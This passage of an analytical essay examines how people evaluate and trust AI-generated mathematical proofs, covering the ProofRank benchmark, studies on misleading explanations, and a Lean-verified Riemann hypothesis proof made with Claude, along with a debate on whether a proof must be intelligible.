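Wrong proofs can also look better than right ones. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong proofs in the comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol's conciseness rating fell by 375 points, while the rating of Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34% of the problems, rose by 303. Many of Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions were short, high-level arguments.

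Language models made nearly all of these judgements, so the ratings are only as reliable as those models. To test the correctness filter, the researchers compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and settled the disagreements by hand. The filter was right on 93.5% of the solutions, but this procedure would miss any error that both models made. The conciseness results were similar when a different model shortened the proofs. For the two measures that use pairwise judgements, the researchers randomised the order of the proofs, corrected for the grader's preference for whichever came first, and compared its choices with a person's. gpt-oss-120b showed no sign of favouring its own proofs, which it rated among the hardest to follow.

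ProofRank mainly gives evidence about whether a proof is easy to follow and quick to check. It doesn't test whether a reader can find the main idea or use it elsewhere. Petrov and colleagues present the benchmark as groundwork for studies with people.

### What happens when people read

Readers can find a proof helpful even when it is wrong. Petrov and colleagues cite a study by Collins and others, who found that the correctness of a model's mathematics and how helpful people perceive it to be are correlated but can diverge substantially. This makes sense, since a mathematician may find a missing idea in a flawed proof or learn nothing new from a correct one.

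More worryingly, an explanation may persuade people of something false. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged eight answers from an AI, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 participants. Those who saw only a case for the answer trusted wrong answers much more often than the other groups. Those who saw points for and against were the least likely to be misled. A proof also contains only the case for its conclusion, so a list of its doubtful steps might help readers in the same way, although the explanations in the experiment weren't proofs.

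Mathematicians are good at spotting clear mistakes in short arguments. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) summarises a 2012 experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked readers' eye movements. The mathematicians rejected every argument with a clear mistake, while undergraduates rejected about half of them. The undergraduates spent more of their time on formulas than the mathematicians did, and less on checking whether each step followed from the one before.

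Generated proofs may be harder to check than those test items. Idrissi (2026) uses language models heavily for research and has found that a model can surround one mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that polished writing makes a gap harder to notice (*YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*). This is one mathematician's account, but First Proof's referees had similar complaints in June.

Reviewers of research papers miss errors too. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven AI-written preprints from OpenAI, and the company's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The internal review may have caught many other errors before release, so these cases don't show what share of errors it misses. Outside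 reviews also vary in depth. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the assessments of ten OpenAI results only partly checked several of the proofs' dependencies.

None of these studies timed people checking generated proofs. How long checking takes also depends on how familiar the argument is. In ProofRank, 24% of the models' correct solutions used a method not found in the collected human solutions. In geometry, models often calculated with coordinates or complex numbers, and in number theory they often used obscure results from the literature. The human collection was incomplete, so these methods aren't necessarily new.

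*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) separates proofs that take a different route from those that only give more or less detail. A model judge put 371 AI proofs in the first group and flagged 29 proofs as wrong. Two experts confirmed 26 of the 29. In one of the other three, the judge had marked the proof wrong for omitting a case about cubes, which the human proof covered but the statement didn't require. A different level of detail adds little work for the reader, but a different route takes longer to check because knowing the usual proof no longer helps. The reader is also more likely to learn something from a different route.

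Some mathematicians may not want to read the proofs. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, as feeling "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when a model wrote part of it. Buzzard expects a model to hide gaps in its argument, whereas a human author at least believes the argument. Readers who doubt a proof can try formalising it. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a controlled study in which participants tended to formalise written proofs more accurately with AI tools than without them.

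### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros control how closely the primes follow their average spacing. The release also proves the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family.

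The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It came with a four-page announcement but no conventional paper. Alpöge wrote that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable "slop". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the draft had about 60,000 pages.

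Lean's community certified the result the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. These checks address most worries about Lean certificates, including that the formal statement might not match the intended one and that the kernel might have a bug.

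Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading the code at the speed of ordinary English prose would take more than 13 working years, not counting time to think about it.

Mathematicians began to shorten and explain the proof almost immediately. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) keeps a record of this work, and Rubinstein contributed a guide to it, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in two much shorter editions. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) then gave a short derivation based on this work.

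| Date | Version | Length | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean code | About 17 million lines | Both hypotheses |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | The Riemann hypothesis, if thirteen unproved statements hold |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact edition, in Lean | About 76,000 lines | Both hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's readable edition, in Lean | About 300,000 lines | Both hypotheses |
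| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | The Riemann hypothesis, if a further arithmetic bound holds |

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so conciseness and readability can conflict in Lean too. At Cutts's reading speed, the compact edition would take about 16 eight-hour days to read and the readable one about 63. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the compact edition after five hours.

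These texts convey part of the idea. Rubinstein's guide deduces the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. In Holtz's version, a zero in the wrong place would affect a transform of a certain sum over primes in a way that a one-sided bound on an average of that sum would rule out. But neither text proves the bound it depends on. Rubinstein reduces the main inequality to the thirteen statements, and Holtz explicitly leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. A reader who wants a complete argument for the hardest part still has to go to the Lean code.

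A specialist can now follow the outline, and a computer can check every step in hours, but a person can't yet check the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. It's too early to know how much of the method will help with other problems.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying in late November, of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. The speed with which the code was shortened in the first two weeks suggests that it could be quicker, although shortening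 code is not the same as explaining it.

A human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo gave people much less reason to believe the theorem than the code did, though they could read it in the ordinary sense. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

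### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that Alpöge's code is a proof. They hold that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on. Their main reason is that a proof gives a reader grounds to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because the reader can in principle check it alone. They grant that ordinary proofs contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often have to trust colleagues in other fields.

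The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg expressed a similar view a year before the release. Cutts reports that when Ellenberg was asked about a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he replied, "That's not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis."

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised plans to verify software by formal proof. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this with a long, tedious verification. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the underlying dispute as being about moving trust from human reading to machine checking.

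The people who maintain Lean and its library accepted the Riemann proof within a day, when hardly anyone could explain it. If a community's acceptance is enough to make something a proof, the code became one on 21 November. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could fairly reply that compiling a file isn't the social process they had in mind. The guides, rewritten editions and lectures that followed are much closer to that process, and they exist because people took the code seriously. This counts against the prediction that nobody would bother with a long formal verification, at least when the theorem is famous.

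The opposing view is that a checked derivation is a proof and an explanation is a separate good. Cutts argues that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable checker has to accept that this is a proof. Defenders of this view can also answer the point about relying on other people's word, because Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks. Anyone can repeat the checks instead of taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word.

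De Toffoli and Duede's side has a good reply to this. Someone who runs the checker learns that a program accepted a file, but still has to trust the program, the computer and the experts who vetted the definitions. The result is excellent evidence, but like a reading from a reliable instrument, it doesn't let that person say why the theorem follows.

However, the same is true of most readers of very long human proofs, who check a few parts and trust other people for the rest. De Toffoli and Duede require only that a reader could check a proof in principle, and someone could spend 13 years reading the code. To exclude the code, they need to rely on intelligibility rather than checkability. Perhaps their best argument is that somebody understands each part of a long human proof, even if nobody understands it all. When a part fails, that person knows what it was for and may be able to repair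 it.

That advantage doesn't seem enough to make intelligibility part of the definition of a proof. Whether people can understand a text depends on who they are and what they have learned so far. If mathematicians eventually master Alpöge's argument, it would be odd to say that the unchanged code had become a proof. A defender of intelligibility could reply that the proof would be the later explanation, not the code. The disagreement is then mostly about which text to call a proof, since both sides accept that the code shows the theorem is true but doesn't explain why.

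It seems clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof and that people don't yet understand it well. Mathematicians can already use the theorem as a premise, and many published results assume it. *The Shape of Math To Come* defends building on formally verified papers in this way, provided the reader can tell what the formal statements mean. But mathematicians can't yet adapt the proof's method to their own problems. Idrissi, who values understanding more than solving open problems, also thinks knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but wouldn't consider the work finished if the proof were a huge case-by-case check.

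The choice of word still affects who gets credit. If "proof" means any checked derivation, someone who later explains one has proved nothing new and may get little recognition. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) says that people who publish AI-assisted results have a responsibility to find intuitive explanations for them. In a lecture quoted by McBurnett, Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Persiflage similarly tells students that the goal is to understand, not to race to get there first "by button pressing".

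Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, makes the most concrete proposal. Mathematicians would define what counts as a "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. Such explanations are hard to judge. Lean can't check whether an explanation makes sense to people, and ProofRank's measures would at best identify the ones that are short and easy to follow. Hiring and prize committees would probably have to ask readers what new things they could do after reading an explanation.
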